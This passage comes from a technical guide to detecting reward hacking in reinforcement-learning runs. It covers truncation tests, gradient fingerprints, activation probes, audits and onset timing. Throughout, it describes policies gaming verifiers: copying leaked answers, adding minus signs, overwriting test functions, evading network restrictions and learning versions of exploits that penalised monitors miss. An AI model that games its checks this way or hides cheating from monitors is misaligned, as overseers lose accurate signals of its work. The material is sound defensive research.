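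If the verifier accepts 60% of responses to the originals and 45% of those to the copies, the gap of 15 points is nearly five times its standard error of about 3 points. Memorised answers would produce a gap like this, so the pairs can detect memorisation, which canaries miss. A response containing only a brace would pass on both versions and produce no gap.

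## Testing the reasoning and the model's internals

A policy that copies a leaked answer or recites a memorised one gives the right answer. A reference checker accepts it and a canary with a wrong reference rejects it, so neither result distinguishes it from an honest solution. The difference is in how the policy reached the answer, and several groups have tried to detect shortcuts from its written reasoning or from the numbers inside the network. The same methods might reveal exploits of the answer checker when a team has no good reference checker, but most of the evidence comes from leaked answers and from code. Of the methods below, only the truncation test has been tried on a mathematics checker that accepted wrong answers.

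### Cutting the reasoning short

An honest policy usually needs most of its reasoning to reach the answer, but a policy that takes a shortcut can often answer almost at once. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a test based on this difference.

1. Cut a response's reasoning at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. Add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, which forces the policy to answer immediately.
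3. Sample five answers at each cut and record the fraction that the training verifier accepts.
4. Plot that fraction against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under the curve is the score, between 0 and 1.
5. Flag the response if its score exceeds the starting policy's average.

Here is an invented example with five cuts:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
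| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Copied answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The score uses only the policy and the training verifier, so nobody has to know the exploit in advance.

For the mathematics experiments, Wang, Joshi and colleagues took 24,379 fairly hard training problems and planted one of two loopholes. In the first setting, each prompt began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. In the second, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Policies trained with this verifier often solved the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, as in one response that derived n = 22 and answered −22.

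The researchers labeled the exploits by rescoring the answers with a sound verifier or by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged responses that are exploits and the share of exploits that the test flags. If half of the responses are exploits, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.7 can be a poor result.

On a mixture of problems with and without leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning and judged whether the policy was cheating levelled off near 0.7. The reading model did especially badly on the minus-sign exploit because the reasoning before the minus signs looked normal, but TRACE detected it because the policy gave negative numbers wherever its reasoning was cut off. When only half of the training problems had the flawed verifier, TRACE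 still rose above 0.8 once the policy had learned the exploit. On coding tasks with leaked solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter reading model.

The score stayed flat in runs without a loophole, except in one GRPO run, where it fell, so ordinary learning did not cause false alarms. Response length and divergence from the starting policy changed similarly with and without the exploit.

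A team can catch the minus-sign exploit more simply than with TRACE, by regrading the response against a wrong reference. The verifier accepts −22 whatever the reference is, so one verifier call is enough. TRACE is more useful for leaked answers, which regrading misses.

TRACE should also miss exploits that require solving the problem. A policy that writes 12001 where the answer is 12000 has to find the answer first, so its early answers fail and its score looks like an honest policy's. TRACE also can't test a response that is only a lone brace, because there is no reasoning to cut. In a coding run, Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to leave a 1.5-billion-parameter policy out of the comparison because it had stopped writing any reasoning.

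False alarms are also possible, because a policy that already knows the answer but keeps writing gets a high score without cheating. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on problems known to have no loophole and raising the threshold to account for it, but they did not test the correction. They also warn against tasks with few possible answers, such as multiple choice, where the policy can guess and the written reasoning may matter little. If the starting policy already cheats, its average score is too high to serve as a threshold.

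Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used the scores to look for an unknown loophole. They split the responses into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and asked a language model to compare them, and it identified the leaked problem numbers. But they had already told the model in the prompt that cheating cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

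The overhead of this test depends mainly on the verifier. Suppose a team tests 100 accepted responses every ten steps, with ten cuts per response and five short answers per cut, or 5,000 answers in total. At 20 tokens each, these add about 10% to the tokens generated by a run with 256 responses of 400 tokens per step. But the verifier has to grade them on top of the usual 2,560 responses per ten steps, which nearly triples its work. Sampling one answer per cut reduces the extra calls to 1,000 but makes each score noisier.

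### Gradient fingerprints

A second method needs no extra answers from the policy. It uses the gradient of a response, which is the direction the parameters would move to make that response more probable. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) suspected that copied and honestly derived answers would have different gradients even if their text looked alike. Their method, GRIFT, compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint.

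A full gradient has billions of entries, so the method attaches small sets of extra parameters to the five layers that change the network's internal representation most, and computes the gradient for those parameters only. It projects this gradient at random down to 1,024 numbers and scales the result to length 1, which gives a fingerprint of the response. K-means clustering then divides the fingerprints into two groups. Someone reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is cheating. In the experiments, a strong language model did this without being told what the loophole was.

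Each response then gets the score

S = exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₀) + exp(−d₁))

where d₁ is its squared distance from the centre of the cheating group and d₀ its squared distance from the centre of the honest one. A score near 1 suggests cheating.

The mathematics test used the same leaked problem numbers as TRACE, so it did not involve a faulty answer checker. The table shows the results as cheating spread. The last two columns give the true share of honest responses in each group.

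| Training step | F1 | Honest responses in the "honest" group | Honest responses in the "cheating" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 82% | 34% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 47% | 4.5% |

In the early steps, TRACE scored at most 0.53, and a language model reading the reasoning scored at most 0.43. GRIFT also scored around 0.8 on code with leaked solutions and on multiple-choice logic problems, where cheating meant guessing.

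By step 20, 92% of the responses were cheating. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, so it put many cheating responses in the "honest" group. A team that first ran GRIFT at this point would get a misleading result. A healthy run could have the opposite problem, because the algorithm returns two groups even if every response is honest. The person reading the 32 samples would then have to recognise that neither group is cheating. The experiments did not test this case.

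The reported running time is 2.82 minutes per response with a 4-billion-parameter model, so 1,000 responses would take one machine 47 hours. That seems slow for a gradient over a few layers, since every training step computes gradients for all its responses. The method is worth timing on a team's own hardware before ruling it out.

### Probes and a shortcut direction

The policy already computes activations, the numbers each layer produces for each token, when it writes a response, whereas gradients require an extra pass through the network. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the response from these activations.

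In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of gaming a stated grading rule. They recorded both copies' activations and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large set. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two copies apart. The classifier gives each token a probability of cheating, and the response's score is the average over all tokens and four layers.

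The probe was tested on held-out copies of the models, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% cheating examples. GPT-4o labeled which answers were cheating, and the probe's F1 against those labels ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The signal was strongest at the start of the reasoning in Llama and towards the end in Qwen, so a probe that stops reading early could work for Llama but fail for Qwen.

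These were general instruction tasks with no answer checker, and the probe needed examples of the cheating in advance. Its training labels were based on which copy wrote each response, so it could have learned any difference between the two sets of fine-tuning data, including style. Before the run, a mathematics team could make its own examples by fine-tuning a copy of the starting policy on exploits from the audit, but nobody has yet shown that a probe trained on them would recognise a different exploit.

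Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoided the need for examples of the exploit. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations outside coding. In one pair, a worker whose metric rewards closed tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The average difference between the activations of the two sentences, over 60 of the pairs, gives a direction:

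d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation at the end of the sentence that takes the shortcut, and h⁻ is the activation at the end of the other sentence. A response's shortcut score is the projection of its activations onto *d*.

Wu and Tang tracked this score through 200 steps of GRPO on programming problems, with policies of 3 and 4 billion parameters. When the policy could overwrite the function that tested its code, the score rose closely with the share of cheating responses. Without that access, the score stayed stable. A cheating response scored higher than a non-cheating one 97% of the time, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51% to 57%. The direction changed little during training, as the version recomputed from the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original.

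The 97% applies to an easily visible exploit, which a text search for a redefined test function would also find. Results are worse for less visible cheating. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations to detect copied answers in mathematics, and even with labelled examples its F1 stayed between 0.49 and 0.52. It is not known whether a shortcut direction would respond to a policy that writes a lone brace, or to one that misplaces an angle and is still marked correct.

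Either kind of probe takes little compute during a run, but storing the activations is a larger problem. One step with 256 responses of 400 tokens produces about 3.4 gigabytes if the run saves activations from four layers, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. Computing the score as the policy generates each response, and saving only the score, avoids this storage.

### Estimating exploits that are still rare

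The methods so far examine responses that the policy has already written, so they can't detect an exploit that has not yet appeared in the sample. To look for such exploits, EleutherAI used the importance sampling described earlier, which starts the model's reasoning with words that lead towards an exploit. To get these words, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on exploits without any reasoning. The donor then wrote reasoning that tended to lead to exploits, and the original model continued from the first few words of that reasoning.

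The weighted estimate for a given problem is

estimated rate = average of E × p / q

where E is 1 if the continuation contains a working exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would have written those opening words, and q is the probability that the donor would. If the donor writes an opening with probability 1 in 100 and the original model with probability 1 in 100,000, a success counts as 0.001.

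The openings have to be plausible for the original model, or p becomes so small that the successes get almost no weight. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the original model, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude and −44.5 for openings from a donor based on a different model.

The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common with an AUROC of 0.90 from two checkpoints and 1.00 from three. Openings written by Claude reached only 0.27 from two checkpoints and 0.52 from three. Measuring the probability of example exploits directly also failed, at 0.50 and 0.45, although the same approach worked well for the fixed strings of Lyu and colleagues. Unlike a fixed string such as a lone brace, a program that cheats can be written in many ways.

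The ranking test was an easy one, though, and the absolute rates were badly wrong:

| Checkpoint (training step) | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The estimate at step 76 exceeds 100%, which is impossible for a true rate but can happen when a few heavily weighted successes raise the average. The early errors matter more for monitoring. A run with 256 responses per step would produce an exploit about every 13 steps at the rate measured at the first checkpoint, but only one every 1.3 million steps at the estimated rate. Anyone relying on the estimate would wrongly conclude that the run was safe.

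At step 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the real exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at step 44. This is why the suggestive openings missed most of the early exploits. Probes that look for an intention to cheat may also miss them. If a policy first finds an exploit by accident, there may be no intention to detect until training has reinforced it.

EleutherAI tried the method only on code, and the donor model needs working examples of each exploit. At each checkpoint, the method requires sampling one to three continuations per problem and opening length, and computing the probabilities of the openings under both models. In mathematics, this might be practical for a few suspected exploits that have no fixed wording, such as getting a generative verifier to finish the solution itself.

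### What happens when training penalises the signal

If a signal that detects an exploit is subtracted from the reward, the policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the exploit or by finding a version that the signal misses. Training tends to produce whichever is easier to reach from the policy's current behaviour. Either change makes the signal fall, so a low reading no longer shows that the run is clean.

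Wu and Tang's penalty illustrates how this could happen. They compare the shortcut scores of the responses to one problem and standardise each one as z, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. A response with a below-average score keeps its reward *r*. For the others, the better of their two versions sets the reward to

r × (1 − 2σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which is at least one half when z is positive. The new reward is therefore zero or negative for every response with an above-average score.

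If all eight responses in a group cheat successfully, every advantage is zero without the penalty. With the penalty, the responses that look least like shortcuts keep their full reward while the rest lose theirs, so GRPO makes the less detectable version of the exploit more probable.

Overall, the penalty cut the share of cheating responses from 99.9% to 24.9% with one policy and from 78.9% to 15.1% with the other. In runs where cheating was impossible, it left accuracy almost unchanged. But 15% to 25% of responses still involved cheating, and these may be the ones the shortcut score detects least well. A team that adopted this penalty would have to measure again how well the score separates cheating from honest work before using the score as an alarm.

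Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect the same problem with TRACE but did not test for it. A policy penalised for early success could write ordinary reasoning, give honest answers wherever that reasoning was cut off, and add the minus sign only when the reasoning was complete. They point to earlier work in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their cheating from it.

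Filtering training data applies the same pressure more weakly. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped a run early, used GRIFT to discard suspicious responses and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. This raised true accuracy in mathematics from 30.5% to 37.1%. Fine-tuning on a random selection of responses gave 32.0%, and a policy trained without leaked answers reached 48.4%. About 12% of the responses that GRIFT kept still involved cheating. Fine-tuning on these teaches the policy to cheat in ways that GRIFT misses, so repeated filtering could make GRIFT less useful.

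If a team penalises one of these signals, it should also have a different kind of check that isn't part of the reward. Exact comparison of integer answers is a good choice for detecting exploits of the answer checker, because a policy can't pass it by changing its reasoning or activations while the answer stays wrong. The comparison doesn't help with leaked answers. For those, the team would have to replace the leaked answer with a wrong one and see whether the policy gives the wrong answer.

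## Having people read accepted responses

A person who works out the answer to a problem can tell whether an accepted response is right without relying on the training verifier, a second model or the policy's activations. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor can extract this knowledge of correctness from the training log. Readers also notice tricks that nobody thought to write a detector for.

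A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses, and someone who takes three minutes to read each one gets through 20 an hour. A team can read only a few hundred, so it matters which ones it picks and what it concludes from them.

### The audit step by step

1. Save the training responses as for rescoring, along with each problem's stored answer.
2. Collect the responses that the verifier has accepted since the last audit.
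3. Draw 60 of them at random, with no more than one per problem.
4. Draw another 60 from places where exploits are more likely.
5. Add 20 rejected responses, remove all verdicts and step numbers, and shuffle.
6. Have two people label every response independently.
7. Settle their disagreements, then calculate the hacked share from the random 60 alone.

Each reader needs about seven hours for the 140 responses.

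For step 1, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends saving the full text of every response to a file, along with each component of its reward and flags for notable behaviour. A team that discovers a trick late in the run can then search earlier training steps for it without generating new responses.

The audit focuses on accepted responses for the same reason rescoring does. If the verifier accepts 40% of responses and 5% of those are hacks, a reader needs to sample 59 accepted responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a hack, compared with 149 responses from the whole log.

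The 20 rejected responses help keep readers blind to the verifier's verdicts. If readers knew that the verifier had accepted every response, they would know each verdict even after the labels were removed.

The first audit should cover accepted responses from the starting policy, before any updates, because most verifiers accept some wrong answers from the beginning. After that, a reasonable schedule for a short run is an audit every 50 steps and an extra one whenever an automatic alarm fires. Six audits in 300 steps take each reader about 42 hours. This schedule would still miss the start of an exploit that takes hold at step 40, so reading can't replace the automatic counts. A team with less time can read fewer responses at each audit. If 5% of accepted responses are hacks, a random sample of 20 includes at least one hack 64% of the time, and two such samples together include at least one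 87% of the time.

### What a small random sample can show

The formula for canary acceptances, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one hack, with the hacked share in place of *p*. Setting it to 95% gives the sample size:

| Hacked share | Accepted responses to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These sizes assume that the readers recognise every hack. If they overlook one in five, the 59 becomes 74.

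When readers find no hacks, the team should report an upper limit and not a share of zero. With 95% confidence, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 60 responses without a hack it is 4.9%, so the result to write down is "0 of 60, at most 4.9%". Statistical software often gives 6.0% for the same data, because a two-sided interval reserves half of the 5% error for the lower end. Either figure is fine if the report says which one it is.

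If readers find three hacks in 60 responses, the estimated share of hacks among accepted responses is 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 13.9%, so one audit can't distinguish a mild problem from a serious one. It can still reveal a large change. An audit of 60 finds four or more hacks only 3% of the time if the share is still 2%, as at the start, but 86% of the time if it has risen to 10%.

As with rescoring, drawing one response per problem guards against clusters of hacks on the same problem. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open 35-billion-parameter model, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories, which are complete records of an AI agent's actions on a task. The audit confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at the same task, so they are evidence about one faulty task rather than four independent events.

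### Choosing the other 60

A random sample measures the hacked share well but finds new exploits slowly. If an exploit accounts for 0.5% of accepted responses, a random sample of 60 has only a 26% chance of including it. The other 60 readings are therefore split among three places, with about 20 each.

Responses on which the training verifier and the reference checker disagree are an obvious choice to read, since at least one of them must be wrong and someone has to read the response to find out which. If the reader finds that the reference checker parsed a new answer format incorrectly, the team can avoid stopping a healthy run.

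A response that is the only accepted one in its group of eight is worth reading because GRPO gives it the largest advantage, 2.65. It also tends to come from a hard problem, where exploits make up a larger share of accepted responses. If the policy writes an accepted exploit in 2% of its responses to every problem, exploits make up 29% of the accepted responses on a problem that it solves honestly 5% of the time, but only 3% on one that it solves honestly 70% of the time. Most lone successes will still be honest, so being the only accepted response is a reason to read it but doesn't show that it is an exploit.

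The third source is new answer strings. After stripping spaces and formatting, a script lists every accepted answer that differs from the stored answer, paired with that stored answer, and keeps only the pairs that have not occurred before. The reader reads one example of each pair, starting with the most frequent. The list includes a lone brace, or 12001 for 12000, the first time the verifier accepts it. It also includes harmless rewrites such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

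The share of hacks among these 60 is a poor estimate of the share in the whole run, because the team picked them for being suspicious. Suppose 400 of 10,000 accepted responses are in the three suspicious places. Readers find 30 hacks in a random sample of 60 from the 400, and none in a random sample of 60 from all 10,000. Pooling the two samples gives 30 of 120, or 25%, which is far too high. Half of the 400 are probably hacks, which makes 200, or 2% of all accepted responses. The second sample is consistent with this, since at 2% a sample of 60 contains no hacks about 30% of the time.

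Lyu and colleagues needed the same correction when they tested the rule-based checker that served as their reference. They labelled 200 responses by hand without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the checker agreed on 195 (97.5%). The sample came from several strata of different sizes, and weighting by stratum size raised the agreement to 99.7%, so the disagreements came mostly from strata that were small in the full data. In all five disagreements, the policy had found the correct answer but had not put it in a box.

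### Labelling

The reader should work out the answer before looking at the one in the response, because someone who reads a confident solution first may make the same mistake. Relying on the stored answer instead isn't safe, since some stored answers are wrong and an honest response to such a problem can look like an error. For competition problems that take longer than a few minutes, the reader can use a published solution or a short computation instead of working by hand.

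Readers need only three labels for the answer: right, wrong and undecided. The team can then calculate the hacked share twice, counting undecided responses first as right and then as wrong. With one wrong and two undecided responses among 60, the share is between 1.7% and 5%.

Right answers that follow from wrong reasoning are harder to classify. A verifier that checks only the final answer makes no error by accepting one, but the response may be a guess or a copy of a leaked answer, and rewarding it teaches the policy nothing about mathematics. If readers find two wrong answers and six right answers with invalid reasoning among 60 responses, the hacked share is 3% if only wrong answers count and 13% if invalid reasoning counts too. Readers who use different rules will disagree constantly, and a reader who changes rules halfway through a run will create a false trend. Recording the answer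 and the reasoning as separate labels avoids having to choose one rule, but the team must still decide beforehand which label triggers an alarm. It should also decide how to count a correct answer written outside the box, which was the only source of disagreement in the hand audit by Lyu and colleagues.

Readers don't need to judge whether the policy meant to cheat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes this position on cheating in tests of AI models, saying that what matters for a measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood about the rules.

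Two readers per response make it possible to measure how reliable the labels are. Raw agreement is misleading when hacks are rare. Suppose each reader marks three of 100 responses as wrong, and two of the three are the same. The readers agree on 98 responses, but two people who each marked 3% at random would agree on about 94. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

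Here it is (0.98 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.66. Published audits report higher values:

| Audit | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Two people against GPT-4o, 1,000 responses | κ = 0.93, F1 = 0.98 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Rule-based checker against a blind hand audit, 200 responses | 195 matches |
| Lyu and colleagues | Two blind readers, 30 shared responses | κ = 1.0 |
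| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Five blind readers, 120 responses | Krippendorff's α = 0.897 |

(Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for more than two readers.)

The kappa of 0.93 measures agreement between each person and GPT-4o, not between the two people. Huang and colleagues took 200 responses from each of five datasets. Kappa ranged from 0.91, on the Skywork-OR1 mathematics problems and on general science, to 0.96 on DeepScaleR.

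Lyu and colleagues got their perfect score in an audit of 150 logged responses, which included exploits and other accepted errors. Two annotators labelled the responses without seeing any verdicts. Both labelled the same 30 and agreed on all of them, but by the same formula as before, they could still disagree on up to 9.5% of a larger set. Their labels also matched the reference checker on all 150 responses.

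In the fourth audit, five of the researchers rated a known trick as absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 responses, without seeing the training step or the reward. All five agreed on 85 responses, and in 34 of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one level. But they had a definition of the trick. Recognising a trick that nobody has described is harder, and none of these audits measured how often readers manage it.

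### Language models as first readers

A language model can read every accepted response in a run, which people can't. But it makes mistakes that people would not, so it makes sense for the model to flag responses and for people to check them.

People should also read a random sample of the unflagged responses, because the hacks confirmed among the flagged ones give only a lower limit on the total. Suppose the model flags 200 of 10,000 accepted responses and readers confirm that 150 are hacks. If they then read a random 299 of the other 9,800 and find no hacks, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the 9,800, or about 98, are hacks. The hacked share of all accepted responses would then be between 1.5% and about 2.5%.

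The most detailed test of a model reader is the rubric study in the last row of the table, by Wang, Hao and colleagues. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on instruction following and medical questions. One language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and a second added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs the policy learned to collect the bonus. The researchers logged the two scores separately, so they could date the start of each exploit to the first step at which the bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had each passed a threshold. They repeated this with 12 combinations of thresholds, kept the most common step, and recorded the earliest and latest as a range.

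They then gave the logs to an agent, a language model that could open responses from any step, run Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. They showed it the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but didn't tell it what the bonus was for. The agent compared early and late responses, proposed a possible trick, counted how often it appeared across the run and narrowed down the step where it began. For comparison, a simpler model reader was given three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

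| Rewarded feature and task | Start of the exploit (range) | Agent | Simple reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Fixed structure, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Certain words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Friendly closing phrases, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
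| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

The agent raised an alert on all six runs. Four of its estimates fell inside the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. The simple reader missed every medical run, and showing it the scores didn't help. On the first run it raised an alert 146 steps before the exploit began. When the researchers repeated the test, its estimates had a standard deviation of about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent.

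The simple reader failed because it never compared early answers with late ones, which is how this kind of exploit is found. After labelling the shuffled responses, people should also compare a few dozen from the starting policy with a few dozen recent ones. Comparing only the two ends of the run is enough to find an exploit but not to tell when it began. In an early trial, an agent that did this dated the start of one exploit to step 631, the last checkpoint, although it had begun at about step 116.

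The agent used about 1.7 million tokens to read a run, which cost about five cents at the prices the researchers paid, so expense is no obstacle. False alarms may be a problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the agent only on the six runs that contained an exploit, so its false alarm rate on healthy runs is unknown. The agent also read finished logs, in which the exploit was common among the late responses. A live monitor at step 120 would have had much less evidence.

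The agent's descriptions were also imprecise. On the run that rewarded friendly closing phrases, it reported padding with commentary, and with a different underlying model it reported that the answers were getting longer, so someone still has to read the responses behind the alert. The test also covered only stylistic tricks in open-ended answers, not wrong mathematics in ordinary-looking solutions.

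### What developers and government institutes report

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined model readers and people in this way when it searched its agent evaluations for cheating. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, it had tested too many models for anyone to read every transcript, so it used language models to search the logs. People then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to continue such reviews after they adopt a new benchmark. The equivalent for a training run is to keep auditing after the first few audits find no exploits.

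Reading transcripts also reveals ordinary faults. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found refusals and broken tools, as well as distinctive ways that models fail. In a mathematics run, the equivalent faults would be truncated problems or wrong stored answers.

CAISI and the British institute tested finished models, but some developers have described audits during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes regular offline audits of agent trajectories throughout reinforcement learning, because a policy may find shortcuts that the tests before training missed. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% for the whole run, though this counts only the hacks that the audits caught.

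Anthropic appears to have reviewed transcripts on a much larger scale. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of one of its safety assessments, reports that the company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarise text in stages. A model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A random sample would need about 6,000 episodes for a 95% chance of containing at least one attempt, so human readers alone would probably never have seen one.

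Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built an automatic classifier to monitor them. Most training had since resumed, but some environments would stay paused until people had reviewed them.

All these programmes deal mainly with agents that use tools. They support the general method of letting models search and people confirm, but none reports a hacked share for a mathematics verifier, so they don't give a mathematics team a normal rate to compare with its own.

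### Feeding the labels back into training

A team that has labelled responses can also use the labels to change the reward. The MiMo team's grader sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero before the training algorithm calculates the advantages. If the verifier accepts four responses in a group of eight, each accepted response normally gets an advantage of 1.00. If two of the four are confirmed hacks and their reward is set to zero, the two honest ones get 1.73 and the hacks get −0.58.

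This affects only the responses that someone has labelled. Moya and colleagues worked out a correction that uses a partial audit to push against hacks in general. Let *g* be the direction in parameter space that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and *h* the direction that makes hacked responses more probable. Subtracting *h* from the update would reduce hacks, but correct responses share parameters with them and can suffer too. In a small simulation, this simple version at first reduced both. The researchers therefore remove the part of *h* that lies along *g*:

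correction = −λ (h − ((h · g) / (g · g)) g)

λ sets the strength. The remainder does not immediately change the acceptance rate, so if the verifier never rejects a correct response, any probability that hacked responses lose goes to correct ones.

To estimate *h* from a partial audit, auditors weight each hack they find by the inverse of its chance of being selected. If they read a random quarter of the accepted responses, each hack they find counts four times.

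Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the half-billion-parameter model and digit-replacement task described earlier, where 2.2% of responses to test prompts were correct after training with ordinary GRPO. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when each had a one-in-four chance of an audit.

That is a large effect from a partial audit, but the task was a toy, with one exploit planted by the researchers and only 20 rounds of training. A program can compute the right digits, so the labels could be free of the errors that human readers make. On a real run with several exploits, the correction can only work against those that the audit includes. If the auditors read only disagreements between two checkers, they will never see an exploit that fools both, and the correction will ignore it. Reading very few responses makes the estimate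 of *h* noisy, because each hack then gets a large weight.

If the auditors' labels affect the reward, training will favour the hacks they miss, as it does with any signal it penalises. Anthropic says it modified its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. As a simple precaution, a mathematics team can keep the random 60 out of training, so that it still estimates the hacked share from responses whose labels never changed the policy.

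The amount of reading is the larger obstacle. In a run with 256 responses per step, half of them accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones means reading 32 responses per step, or 9,600 over 300 steps. At three minutes each, that is 480 hours of reading. A team that wants the correction would in practice need a program to supply most of the labels, such as one that compares integer answers exactly, and could have people read only the responses to problems the program can't check.

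## How early each signal fires

A team that can't run every check needs to know which ones would detect an exploit earliest. Three quantities describe how early an alarm is. The training step shows how much of the run the team may have to repeat. The number of times the exploit has been rewarded shows how much it has been reinforced. The share of responses that use the exploit shows how far the policy has changed. These measures can rank two alarms differently, as the modelled run below shows.

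The onset of an exploit is also less definite than a single step number suggests. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a range of possible onsets 11 steps wide for one exploit and 142 steps wide for another, which spread slowly. Crude exploits are easier to date. Lyu and colleagues applied their onset rule to only 28 of the 200 outputs in each check and still found 13 of the 14 onsets, each within ten steps of the onset they found using the other 172 outputs.

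### Published onsets

| Study | Policy | Verifier | Step | Signal that showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, two planted patterns | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Language models comparing answers | 40–60 | Exact checker and pattern detectors |
| Egashira and colleagues, near misses | Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo3-7B | Rules with a planted flaw | Before 50 | Exact checker |
| Li, Wu and Liu, one traced run | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-30B answering yes or no | 149–170 | Response length and text |
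| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Qwen2.5-7B | Rules and a fine-tuned 1.5B model | About 450 | Rescoring with GPT-4o |
| Helff and colleagues | Olmo, 7B | Program for a logic task | About 250 | Same answer on a renamed problem |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | Test file that the policy can edit | Within 100 | Exact check of the puzzle |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Language model with a planted bonus | 68–478 | Gap between two logged scores, and share of the rewarded feature |

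Only the first four rows come from ordinary mathematics or arithmetic. Related failures occur on a similar scale. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite a run that rewarded the policy for agreeing with its own majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

The table can't be used to rank the signals, because each study used its own runs and its own method of dating the exploit. Step numbers are also hard to compare across studies. Huang and colleagues' policy had written about 3.7 million responses by step 450, while Li, Wu and Liu's had written about 2,700 by step 170. Li, Wu and Liu also used a learning rate 500 times that of Lyu and colleagues, though they trained only a small set of added parameters.

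Training settings affect cheating even when the task stays the same. *SimHack* (2026) analyses 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and finds that the onset of cheating depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the starting rate of cheating. Sampling more responses per problem made cheating start earlier, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made it worse.

The timing also varies with the type of exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured whether each rewarded feature appeared more often in good or bad answers over the first 60 steps. Two features that appeared more often in bad answers, with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, took hold at steps 478 and 460. Three that appeared about equally often in both, with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, took hold between steps 68 and 116.

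### A modelled run

In a hypothetical run, the policy writes 256 responses per step, and a share *s* of them use the exploit. This share starts at 0.1%, and its log odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), grow by 0.05 per step. It passes 1% near step 46, 5% near step 79, 10% near step 94 and 50% near step 138. The verifier accepts every response that uses the exploit and half of the others.

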